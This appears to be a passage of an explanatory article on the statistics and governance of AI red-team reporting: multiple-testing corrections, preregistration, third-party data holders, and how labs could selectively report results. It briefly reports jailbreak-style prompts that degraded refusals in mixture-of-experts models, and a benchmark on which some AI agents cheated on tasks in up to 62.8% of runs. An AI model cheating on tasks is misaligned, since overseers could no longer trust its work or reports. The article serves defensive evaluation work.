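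Schultzberg prefers the Bonferroni correction because it makes sample sizes easy to calculate and gives a useful confidence interval for every measure. The intervals that match Holm's procedure are uninformative for the hypotheses it rejects. Schultzberg has a stake in the argument because Spotify's platform supports only Bonferroni, but anyone can check the point about intervals mathematically.

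Schultzberg also shows that many analysts correct for too many tests. Suppose a lab will announce an improvement only if the new model is better on fraud or privacy leaks and at most slightly worse in each of the other ten categories. The tests in those ten categories can only block an announcement, so they cannot cause a false one. The lab needs to correct only for the two improvement tests, which reduces the attempts needed for each from 7,200 to 4,670.

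Requiring all ten conditions to pass makes a good model more likely to fail. If each has an 80% chance of passing and the tests are independent, all ten pass only 11% of the time. For an 80% chance that all ten pass, each test needs a power of about 98%, so the lab may have to use its savings to raise the power.

### The hybrid plan

The economists Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder proposed a compromise for researchers who have a few strong hypotheses and many speculative ones. The researchers test the strong hypotheses on all the data. They explore the speculative ones on a small part of the data, then test the promising ones on the rest.

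In the World Bank post's example, a study has 80% power to test its main hypothesis, and a second hypothesis has only a 10% chance of being true. Testing both on all the data with a Bonferroni correction reduces the power for each to 71%. The expected number of correct rejections is then 0.71 + 0.1 × 0.71 = 0.78, less than the 0.80 from testing the main hypothesis alone.

Under the hybrid plan, the researcher explores 30% of the data and forwards the second hypothesis only if its test statistic exceeds 1.2 in either direction. That happens 27% of the time. Otherwise, the main hypothesis needs no correction, so its average power is 77.6%. If the second effect is real, it has a 63% chance of being forwarded and then a 65% chance of passing a one-sided test on the remaining data. The expected number of correct rejections is

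0.776 + 0.1 × 0.63 × 0.65 = 0.817.

The gain over 0.80 is small, but the researcher also gets a chance to find something new. Anderson and Magruder's figure, 90% as many rejections as an optimal pre-analysis plan, applies to a pure split-sample version in which all hypotheses are equally promising.

With red-team data, the example's family-wise error rate could rise slightly above 5% if the results of the two categories are correlated. This is because the error level for the main test depends on the exploration, and the main test reuses attempts from the same period and judge. A lab can prevent the increase by fixing the shares beforehand.

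For instance, it could test the cyber and biological weapons categories on all their attempts at a significance level of 0.02 each, explore 30% of the attempts in the other ten categories, and test two of those ten on the remaining 70% at 0.005 each. The levels add up to 0.05 whatever the exploration finds. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, cyber and biological weapons would need about 4,990 attempts each, compared with 7,200 under Bonferroni. The other ten would need about 9,900 each, because only 70% of their attempts count towards the test.

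This plan suits a lab with two or three categories that matter much more than the rest. It does not produce a replicability claim, and it helps little if the lab considers all 12 categories equally important.

### False discovery rate control

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false claims among the claims a lab makes. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times α/m, and rejects the null hypotheses for that p-value and every one before it. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

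This standard suits a search for leads. If a lab sends 50 suspected failures to its engineers, five false ones waste some time but do little other harm. The standard is less suitable for a published list of three failures, because each false claim matters on its own.

Controlling the false discovery rate is even riskier for safety claims, because obviously safe categories make it easier for a doubtful one to pass. Suppose nine of 12 categories have tiny p-values in the safety test. At a false discovery rate of 5%, the tenth can pass with a p-value as high as 10 × 0.05/12 = 0.042. If the tolerated rate is 1%, the tenth category needs 317 clean attempts, instead of the 546 that the Bonferroni correction requires. A lab could therefore help a dangerous category pass by adding harmless ones.

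Planning is also harder because, as Schultzberg points out, the sample size depends on how many of the hypotheses are true nulls, which nobody knows beforehand. Schultzberg also cites an estimate that about 70% of the effects tested in online product experiments are null, so that 18% to 25% of significant results are false even when researchers run only one test at the 5% level. A standard that allows more false claims would add to these false results.

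Madras and colleagues needed a method that works when behaviours overlap in unknown ways, so they used a version based on e-values. It rejects the k hypotheses with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which

k × (the k-th largest e-value) / K ≥ 1/α,

and K is the maximum number of hypotheses, fixed beforehand. The guarantee holds under any dependence between tests, but the evidence has to be stronger. With K = 12 and α = 0.1, a single discovery needs an e-value of 120. Under their formula for converting p-values, that takes a p-value of about 0.0004 at best, compared with 0.0083 for Benjamini–Hochberg. They used a refinement that recovers some of this loss.

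Their new method, DISCO, avoids fixing K. It multiplies the evidence for each hypothesis as new queries arrive and corrects at the end for the number of hypotheses it tested. To keep the guarantee, it gives the searching model only a coarse summary of the evidence so far when that model chooses the next query, and it stops collecting data on a hypothesis at preset limits. In their experiments, DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee. A lab looking for unknown behaviours could use it to generate hypotheses and then apply a stricter test to the ones it wants to publish.

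### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates all the failure rates together and pulls each noisy one towards the average. In a simple version, a category with x successes in n attempts gets the estimate

(x + s × average rate) / (n + s),

where s measures how similar the categories are. Suppose the average rate is 4% and s is 100. Twelve successes in 100 attempts then give an estimate of (12 + 4)/200 = 8%, and no successes give 2%. A category with only ten attempts moves further towards the average, so two successes give 5.5% instead of 20%.

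This reduces the exaggeration that comes from reporting the worst-looking categories, and it uses the data from every attempt. A model can also account for several sources of variation at once, such as kind of harm, attack template and target model.

Results from earlier models can add information in the same way. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) simulates animal studies of whether chemicals cause cancer. In most scenarios, adding data from past control groups let researchers cut the current control group from 50 animals to 10 without losing power. An AI lab could use old results to estimate the previous model's failure rate more precisely if the attackers, judge and attack methods have not changed much.

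This method can distort the estimate for a category that really is unlike the others. If 20 of 100 attempts at fraud assistance succeed, the formula reduces the estimate to 12%, although the AI model may have a specific weakness there. Adding harmless categories lowers the average and, with it, every other estimate. The estimates also depend on the assumed pattern of variation, and the statistical model does not by itself cap the FWER. The method is useful for estimating rates in a table that also shows the raw counts, but the report's claims should not rest on it.

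### Fresh attempts after the plan is fixed

A lab that can still make new attempts usually does better by exploring all its existing data and confirming on the new attempts. This gives the same guarantee as a single split and lets the lab direct the new attempts to the categories it wants to test.

The saving can be large. Suppose one of 12 categories has improved from 1% to 0.5%, the other 11 have stayed at 1%, and the lab makes 3,000 exploratory attempts per category on each model. The improved category will be among the best three about 92% of the time. If the lab then tests those three at a significance level of 0.05/3, it needs about 6,300 further attempts in each to have an 80% chance of success overall.

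| Design | Attempts per model in all 12 categories |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni on undivided data | 86,400 |
| Split: 3,000 to explore and 6,300 held out in every category | 111,600 |
| Fresh: 3,000 to explore in every category, then 6,300 in each of three | 54,900 |

The split is the most expensive because the lab has already paid for held-out attempts in the nine categories it drops.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues confirmed their results in this way. They studied models that send each token (a word or word fragment) through a few of many small networks, called experts. Using fewer experts can make these models faster, but it weakened some models' refusals. The researchers' remedy, SafeStart, uses the full number of experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the response.

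The researchers developed the remedy with 472 harmful requests. They froze its settings and specified the analysis before generating responses to 889 other requests that had not influenced any design choice. The table shows how many percentage points harmful compliance rose when a prompt told the model not to refuse.

| Model | Original requests, fewer experts | Original requests, SafeStart | Held-out requests, fewer experts | Held-out requests, SafeStart |
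|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 18.4 | −0.6 | 21.4 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6.6 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| OLMoE | 9.5 | 1.3 | 10.3 | 0.8 |

The weakening appeared again in all three models, and SafeStart again reduced it. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, however, SafeStart removed only 56% of the rise, compared with about 90% on the original requests. For that model, the researchers could not rule out a remaining rise of three percentage points, the limit they had set in advance. Testing only the original requests would have made SafeStart look more effective, though chance may explain part of the difference.

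The 889 requests came from two public collections, AdvBench and CatQA. SafeStart was designed without them, but some may have been in the models' training data. A lab that wants to test for unfamiliar attacks should have people write new ones. The lab also needs to keep access to the exact model version it explored and have enough time before release to run the second round.

### Why no split helps with very rare harms

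For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, a planning sample of 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of containing no examples, so the lab would probably find nothing during exploration. If the lab makes 30,000 attempts and sees three successes, a random split into halves has a 25% chance of putting all three in the same half.

When rates are very low, testing fewer hypotheses still leaves the required sample large. Detecting a fall from 0.01% to 0.005% takes about 727,000 attempts per model with a Bonferroni correction for 12 categories, and about 371,000 with no correction.

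Kaur takes 100,000 independent attempts as a practical ceiling. If the true failure rate is one in 100,000, a lab that makes all 100,000 attempts still has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. For any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, seeing no failures in 100,000 attempts would not even halve the odds that the model has that rate rather than a rate half as high.

Better attacks can help when a harm is too rare to measure with more attempts. In Kaur's positive-control example, an attack campaign breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful try with that campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts do for a harm with a rate of 0.1%. If a harm is still too rare to measure, Kaur recommends that the lab say so and state what other evidence it relies on.

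## Keeping the lab from choosing what to report

A lab can follow any of these methods exactly and still publish a misleading report. The error rates cover only the attempts that enter the analysis and the claims it produces. The lab also decides which attempts to record, who scores them and which results to publish, and significance levels don't limit those decisions. Someone outside the lab can check those decisions only with records that the lab cannot alter afterwards.

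### Selection that the statistics allow

| What the lab does | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| Drops a campaign before it enters the dataset | An outsider's copy of every attempt, made as the attempt happens |
| Merges, splits or renames categories | Dated category definitions, plus stored attempts that an outsider can regroup |
| Changes the judge | The judge's version and instructions, fixed in advance, plus stored responses to score again |
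| Redraws the split | A random seed chosen and published by an outsider |
| Forwards only harmless categories | Planning-sample counts for every category |
| Publishes only some results | An outsider who holds the full results and may publish them |
| Tests a safer version than it releases | The exact version tested, and a rerun of some attacks on the released model |

Discarding a single run can change what a lab reports. In the worked example, the fraud claim depended on eight successes in 150 contractor attempts. If the lab discards one success as a faulty run, seven in 149 remain, the p-value rises from 0.011 to 0.031, and the lab can no longer make the claim. Some runs really are faulty, so readers need to know whether the lab wrote its rule for discarding runs before it saw the results.

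A lab can hide a failure even more easily by redrawing the split. Suppose it pools the example's 300 fraud attempts, 15 of them successful, and randomly holds out half. It plans to test fraud and one other category at the 0.025 level each, so confirming the fraud failure takes at least eight successful attempts in the held-out half. Half of all possible splits put seven or fewer there. If the lab secretly draws three splits, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one hides the failure.

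Changing the judge can change the result without any new attempts. Wan and colleagues got failure rates of 1.9% and 7.7% for the same Llama 3 responses from two of the judges they compared. If the limit were 5%, a lab could decide whether the model passed by choosing between those two judges.

Unlogged attempts are the hardest to expose. Staff could try attacks privately, then fill the official campaign with the ones that failed. Server logs of the red team's use of the model might reveal this, and so might an employee, but the campaign's own records would not, even if they were complete. Records also don't show how hard the attackers tried. The lab needs a positive control or a second red team to check that.

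### A third party that holds half the data

Social scientists have proposed a way to take the held-out data out of the researcher's hands. Fafchamps and Labonne (2017), in *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects*, describe five steps:

1. The researcher assembles a dataset and cleans it, ideally without seeing who received the treatment.
2. A third party splits the data at random, sends one part to the researcher and keeps the other. It scrambles the identifiers so that the researcher cannot work out which records are missing.
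3. The researcher explores the first part freely and revises the analysis after comments from colleagues.
4. A journal's referees ask for further changes, and the researcher makes them using the same part.
5. Once the journal has accepted the paper, the researcher receives the second part and runs the agreed analysis on it unchanged. The journal publishes those results.

The timing of the last step matters as much as the split. The journal commits to publishing the paper before anyone knows the final results, so it cannot reject it for dull or unwelcome results.

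Fafchamps and Labonne compared this arrangement with a pre-analysis plan, in which the researcher names the hypotheses before seeing any data and tests them on the full sample. Their simulations had 100 possible hypotheses, only one of which reflected a real effect. The plan could include ten of them. With the split, the researcher tested all 100 on the first half of the data and retested those with p-values below 0.05 on the second half. Both methods used a Bonferroni correction.

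The better method depended on how likely the plan was to include the real effect. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the results were:

| Chance that the plan names the real effect | Sample size above which splitting finds it more often |
|---|---|
| 25% | 700 |
| 50% | 1,500 |
| 75% | 2,300 |

A researcher who was sure to name the effect in advance did better with the plan than with the split. The split reached 80% power with somewhat fewer than 3,000 observations, but needed at least 10,000 for an effect half as large. When observations came in clusters of 20, it needed about 5,000 with an intra-cluster correlation of 0.05 and about 8,000 with a correlation of 0.1. Equal halves gave more power than a 30/70 or 70/30 split.

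Both methods kept the family-wise error rate (FWER) below 5%. With the split, it ranged from 1.6% to 4.8%. It was lowest when many effects were real, because part of the allowed error rate was assigned to tests of those effects, which can't produce false positives.

These sample sizes are discouraging for red teams. If the failure rate in one category falls from 1% to 0.5% between two models, the effect is only about 0.06 standard deviations. With 100 hypotheses, the same formula requires more than 30,000 attempts in that category, divided between the two models. Fafchamps and Labonne advise against splitting when each observation is very costly and the sample is therefore small.

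However, a lab can use the third party without splitting its data. If the lab has a fixed list of 12 categories, an outsider can hold all the attempts, run Holm's procedure on them as planned and publish the results. This uses the full sample and still prevents the lab from choosing what to report. The lab needs to hold data back only if it wants to explore or to claim replicability.

### Adapting the arrangement to a red team

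Fafchamps and Labonne say that their method is not well suited to researchers who run their own lab experiments, because they have usually seen the data already. They suggest that the lab could embargo the results. The problem is worse for a red team, because an adaptive attacker has to read each response to write the next message.

The people who attack must therefore be separate from the people who plan the tests. Lab staff could explore their own attempts while outside contractors send theirs straight to the holder. With two-team cross-screening, the holder keeps each team's data from the other until both have submitted their plans. In either case, the software that runs the attacks should automatically copy every attempt to the holder, so that if one is later dropped, the two sets of records won't match.

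Several kinds of organisation could hold the data:

- **A government AI institute** can receive hazardous material and does not depend on the lab for income. The organisers of the Gray Swan competition have already given their full dataset to the UK and US institutes. But an institute may be unable to publish something that a lab or its own government wants kept confidential.
- **A non-profit evaluator** has more freedom to publish, though its funding needs scrutiny. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from AI developers themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations. The policy follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that requires evaluators to publish and implement rules on conflicts of interest.
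- **The red-team contractor** already has its own attempts, but it may want the lab's next contract.
- **A separate team inside the lab** can prevent accidental leaks. It offers little protection if the lab's management wants to hide a result.

Before the first attempt, the lab should give the holder a dated record of:

- the exact model version, system prompt and safeguards;
- each category's definition and tolerated rate, and whether the test is for failure or for safety;
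- what counts as one attempt, how many the lab plans in each category, and who will make them;
- the judges' versions and instructions, and the rules for crashed runs and other exclusions;
- how the holder will divide the data, and which results will send a category to the confirming test;
- any earlier attacks on the same model.

The last item comes from a template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), which asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development. Trying another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can try many and report one. To show the danger, Vaccaro tested whether AI models are swayed by an irrelevant number they have just seen, a bias called anchoring. Across 2,430 reasonable versions of the experiment, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher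 could have picked three models from different companies that all showed the human bias and presented them as a robustness check.

Whatever the result, the report should give four numbers for every category: attempts planned, started, excluded and successful. It should print the testing plan, the outcome of every test in it, and each departure from it with a date and a reason. It should also include the planning-sample counts, as Fafchamps and Labonne recommend for the first half of a split sample. Readers could then see if, for example, cyber had ten successes in the planning sample but the lab forwarded only stalking.

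No journal agrees in advance to publish a red-team report, so the lab's contract with the holder has to let the holder publish the table on a fixed date if the lab has not done so. Without that right, the holder may know about a failure and be unable to disclose it.

### Objections to outside custody

Hazardous content is a good reason to withhold transcripts but seldom a reason to withhold counts. The transcript of a successful request for help with a biological weapon may contain instructions that nobody should publish, but the number of successes in 300 attempts usually gives an attacker little help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body. The same rule would work for transcripts. In the few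 cases where even a rate might attract attackers to an open weakness, the holder could confirm that the figure exists and publish it once the weakness is fixed.

The risk to **trade secrets** is limited because the holder needs only prompts, responses and scores, not the model's weights or training methods. If the testing plan is confidential, the lab can publish its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. The hash does not by itself reveal the plan, but changing even one character of the plan would change the hash. When the lab later releases the plan or shows it to an auditor, anyone with the file can therefore check that it is the original. A lab could still register five plans and later reveal only the most convenient, so the holder should also keep a numbered list of every plan it receives.

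**Release deadlines** are a more serious obstacle. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies typically write model reports on aggressive commercial schedules and that evaluators often work under intense time pressure. The final analysis adds little delay because the code already exists, but recruiting outside attackers and settling disputes over scoring take longer. If a lab must release the model before the confirming tests are finished, it can say so and give the date when the holder will publish the results. This keeps the results from going unpublished, but it doesn't protect users who encounter an unreported failure in the meantime.

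The rules need not delay fixing a known failure. An attacker who gets working weapon instructions should alert the lab's safety staff at once, even if the result is in the held-out part of the data. Drug trials make a similar exception by letting an independent committee see results early and stop the trial. The alert gives the lab held-out information, but it cannot bias the tests if the plan already includes every category on a fixed list. The holder should log the alert, and the lab should report the successful attack whether or not the category's results are later statistically significant.

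These answers are more convincing for the most dangerous categories than for the rest. A government institute has a reason to guard data on biological weapons, but may not want to store thousands of attempts at harassment or fraud. For those categories, a non-profit holder and a public plan would be cheaper.

### Reporting standards and how labs meet them

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. One item is whether the report gives conditions that would falsify its conclusions and whether the developer preregistered them. Others are whether it states the number of test questions, the exact model version, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a weak test can score well if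 the developer describes it fully. Its first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and excludes red teaming.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used the checklist to grade the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed for spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria they compared, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, and none stated what would falsify its conclusions.

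| Model | Most criteria met, fully or partly, for any one test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Two analysts graded most tests separately, and then the whole group settled disagreements. The companies could comment. All three reports appeared before STREAM, so the grades describe what developers did without the checklist.

Reed and colleagues also found that the format of one test hid an increase in ability. OpenAI gave o3 virology questions in multiple-choice form, each with one correct answer, and it scored 59%, the same as the older o1. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that the ability had not grown. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required all the correct answers, where o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had no recommended version to follow, because SecureBio only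 published its method afterwards.

Readers who want to compare a published result with its original plan will rarely find the plan. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a system that puts published results into a common format, covering about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The field for a preregistration link was filled for 0.0% of the benchmarks. Some evaluators may have registered plans that the system missed, since it relies on existing databases and automated extraction.

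The same data show how rarely anyone checks a score. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Different settings may explain many of these gaps. But for the 180 combinations that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers published none of the basic settings needed to rerun a test, and outsiders published about 17% of them. Safety benchmarks did better in one respect, because developers were the only source for 0.8% of them, compared with 15.1% of benchmarks for AI agents.

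In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues set out a procedure for the whole evaluation. They observe that developers say very little in recent system cards about why they chose the reported benchmarks or whether they ran others. Under the procedure, evaluators fix their goals, design and project plan, preregister them, and then document each change and the reason for it. Evaluators can revise their goals, which suits red teaming because new kinds of failure turn up. But this means a registered plan can change several times, so readers need every version.

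Others are asking for the same thing. On the funding site Manifund, the developer of a tool for registering AI evaluations cites a 48-author paper on auditing frontier AI companies, which recommends registering evaluation protocols before the results are known. The developer also cites a January 2026 draft from NIST, the US standards agency, that compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. The developer is seeking funding for the tool, but acknowledges that hardly anyone yet uses the kind of record it would provide.

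Official guidance is more general. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government bodies, advises evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. A lab could reasonably claim to have done that without listing every category it tested. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers more practical help to outside evaluators, but it concentrates on existing automated tests, so a human red team writing new attacks would have to adapt it.

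### A preregistered study of AI safety scores

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows that a large AI safety study can be preregistered. Safety tests usually put questions directly to a model, but companies often deploy models inside a scaffold, software that breaks up tasks, calls tools or checks answers. Gringras studied whether scaffolding changes safety scores. Before collecting data, he registered his hypotheses, main statistical model and scoring rules on the Open Science Framework, a public registry.

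The study tested six models on four sets of questions about social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user and the refusal of harmless requests. Each model answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds.

| Scaffold | How it works | Change in safety score |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and may use simple tools | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it | −0.8 points |
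| Map-reduce | The model divides the question, answers the parts separately and combines them | −7.3 points |

Gringras set a margin of two percentage points in advance and tested whether each change fell within it. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both passed. The ReAct result was also statistically significant after Holm's correction (p = 0.017), so the scaffold had a detectable effect that was too small to matter by the registered margin. Without that margin, a company could have described the same result as significant or negligible, whichever suited it.

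Map-reduce lowered scores partly because it changed the test. When the model divided a multiple-choice question, the parts usually lost the answer options and became open-ended questions. In a separate experiment, switching between multiple-choice and open-ended formats moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on otherwise identical questions. Gringras attributes that gap to measurement, since the two formats were also scored differently.

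The averages concealed large differences. On the questions about flattery, map-reduce lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Four of five exploratory findings would also have been different, and some would have reversed, if Gringras had identified refusals by keyword instead of using a model as the judge.

The registration also makes the study's departures from its plan visible:

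- The original questions about flattery turned out not to test it. Gringras registered an addendum with new ones and kept the old ones as a control.
- He added a sixth model after registration and replaced the registered statistical model with another.
- A second registered experiment was supposed to use fresh questions, but its 600 questions were also in the main dataset. He did not run its registered tests and reports the results only as descriptions.
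- Of 62,808 responses, he excluded 2,696. Most of these, 2,000 in all, came from the wrong version of Gemini.

None of this suggests dishonesty, and most of it is normal for a large study. The dated plan lets readers check which choices came first without taking the author's word for it, but they still have to judge whether the changes were reasonable. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the main model used to build the testing software, and Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the work with software built using a different model.

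The study reports its planned responses, its exclusions by cause, and a log of changes. This accounting would suit a red-team report well, though the study is not a red-team exercise and held back no data for a confirming test.

### What laws and codes require

Carro and colleagues point out that most jurisdictions require drug companies to register their trial methods and analysis plans with a regulator beforehand. AI rules are looser. They describe the European Union's Code of Practice as requiring signatories to run state-of-the-art evaluations relevant to the risk in question, and to use independent information in designing them. A lab could meet that requirement and still change its plan after seeing the data, or publish results for only some categories.

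*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but is keeping the text private. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it requires a fixed testing plan or results for every category. Neither set of rules gives readers reason to assume that a system card covers everything the lab tested, so for now they have to rely on the lab's promises and on what outsiders find.

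### What outside testers add

An outside tester can choose the categories itself, so the lab cannot drop one. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, has reports on 78 models and covers 17 benchmarks, including resistance to requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan says it publishes every result. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, a comparison that neither developer would likely have published itself.

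The tracker also draws on public competitions. In the one that ended on November 27, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attack attempts, 2.8% of which succeeded. Few labs could collect that many human attacks on their own.

Gray Swan's approach also has limits. It keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. Its reports on recent models contain different numbers of results, such as 16 for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon, and a reader needs to know whether the missing tests were run. The tracker covers new releases, so it cannot show what a lab learned about a model before releasing it.

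Outsiders need the lab's cooperation to examine those earlier results. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that companies seldom make structured safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify or falsify, which is a problem even when auditors have access. Cotra writes mainly about the risk of losing control of AI, for which no settled measurements exist. A failure rate in a defined category is much easier to audit, provided the lab has stated its limit and its plan.

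Cooperation can also break down over what employees may share. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Early coverage reported that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation (e.g. Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026). A week later, both sides gave public accounts (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, 2026).

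OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It calls this a breach of trust and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said publicly what they shared.

The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak says he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate a security incident. He says talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers fear that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement on safety.

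The public facts are not enough to tell which account is right. Either way, the dispute shows a weakness in relying on staff to pass data to an outsider, because when employees are unsure what they may send, the cautious choice is to send less. A written agreement should therefore list the records the holder will receive, and software should transfer them, so that no employee has to decide case by case.

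The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can subpoena a lab's records without the lab's consent when it investigates possible violations of consumer protection law. Such an investigation usually starts after the models are in use, and it can uncover a dropped red-team campaign only if the lab kept a record of it.
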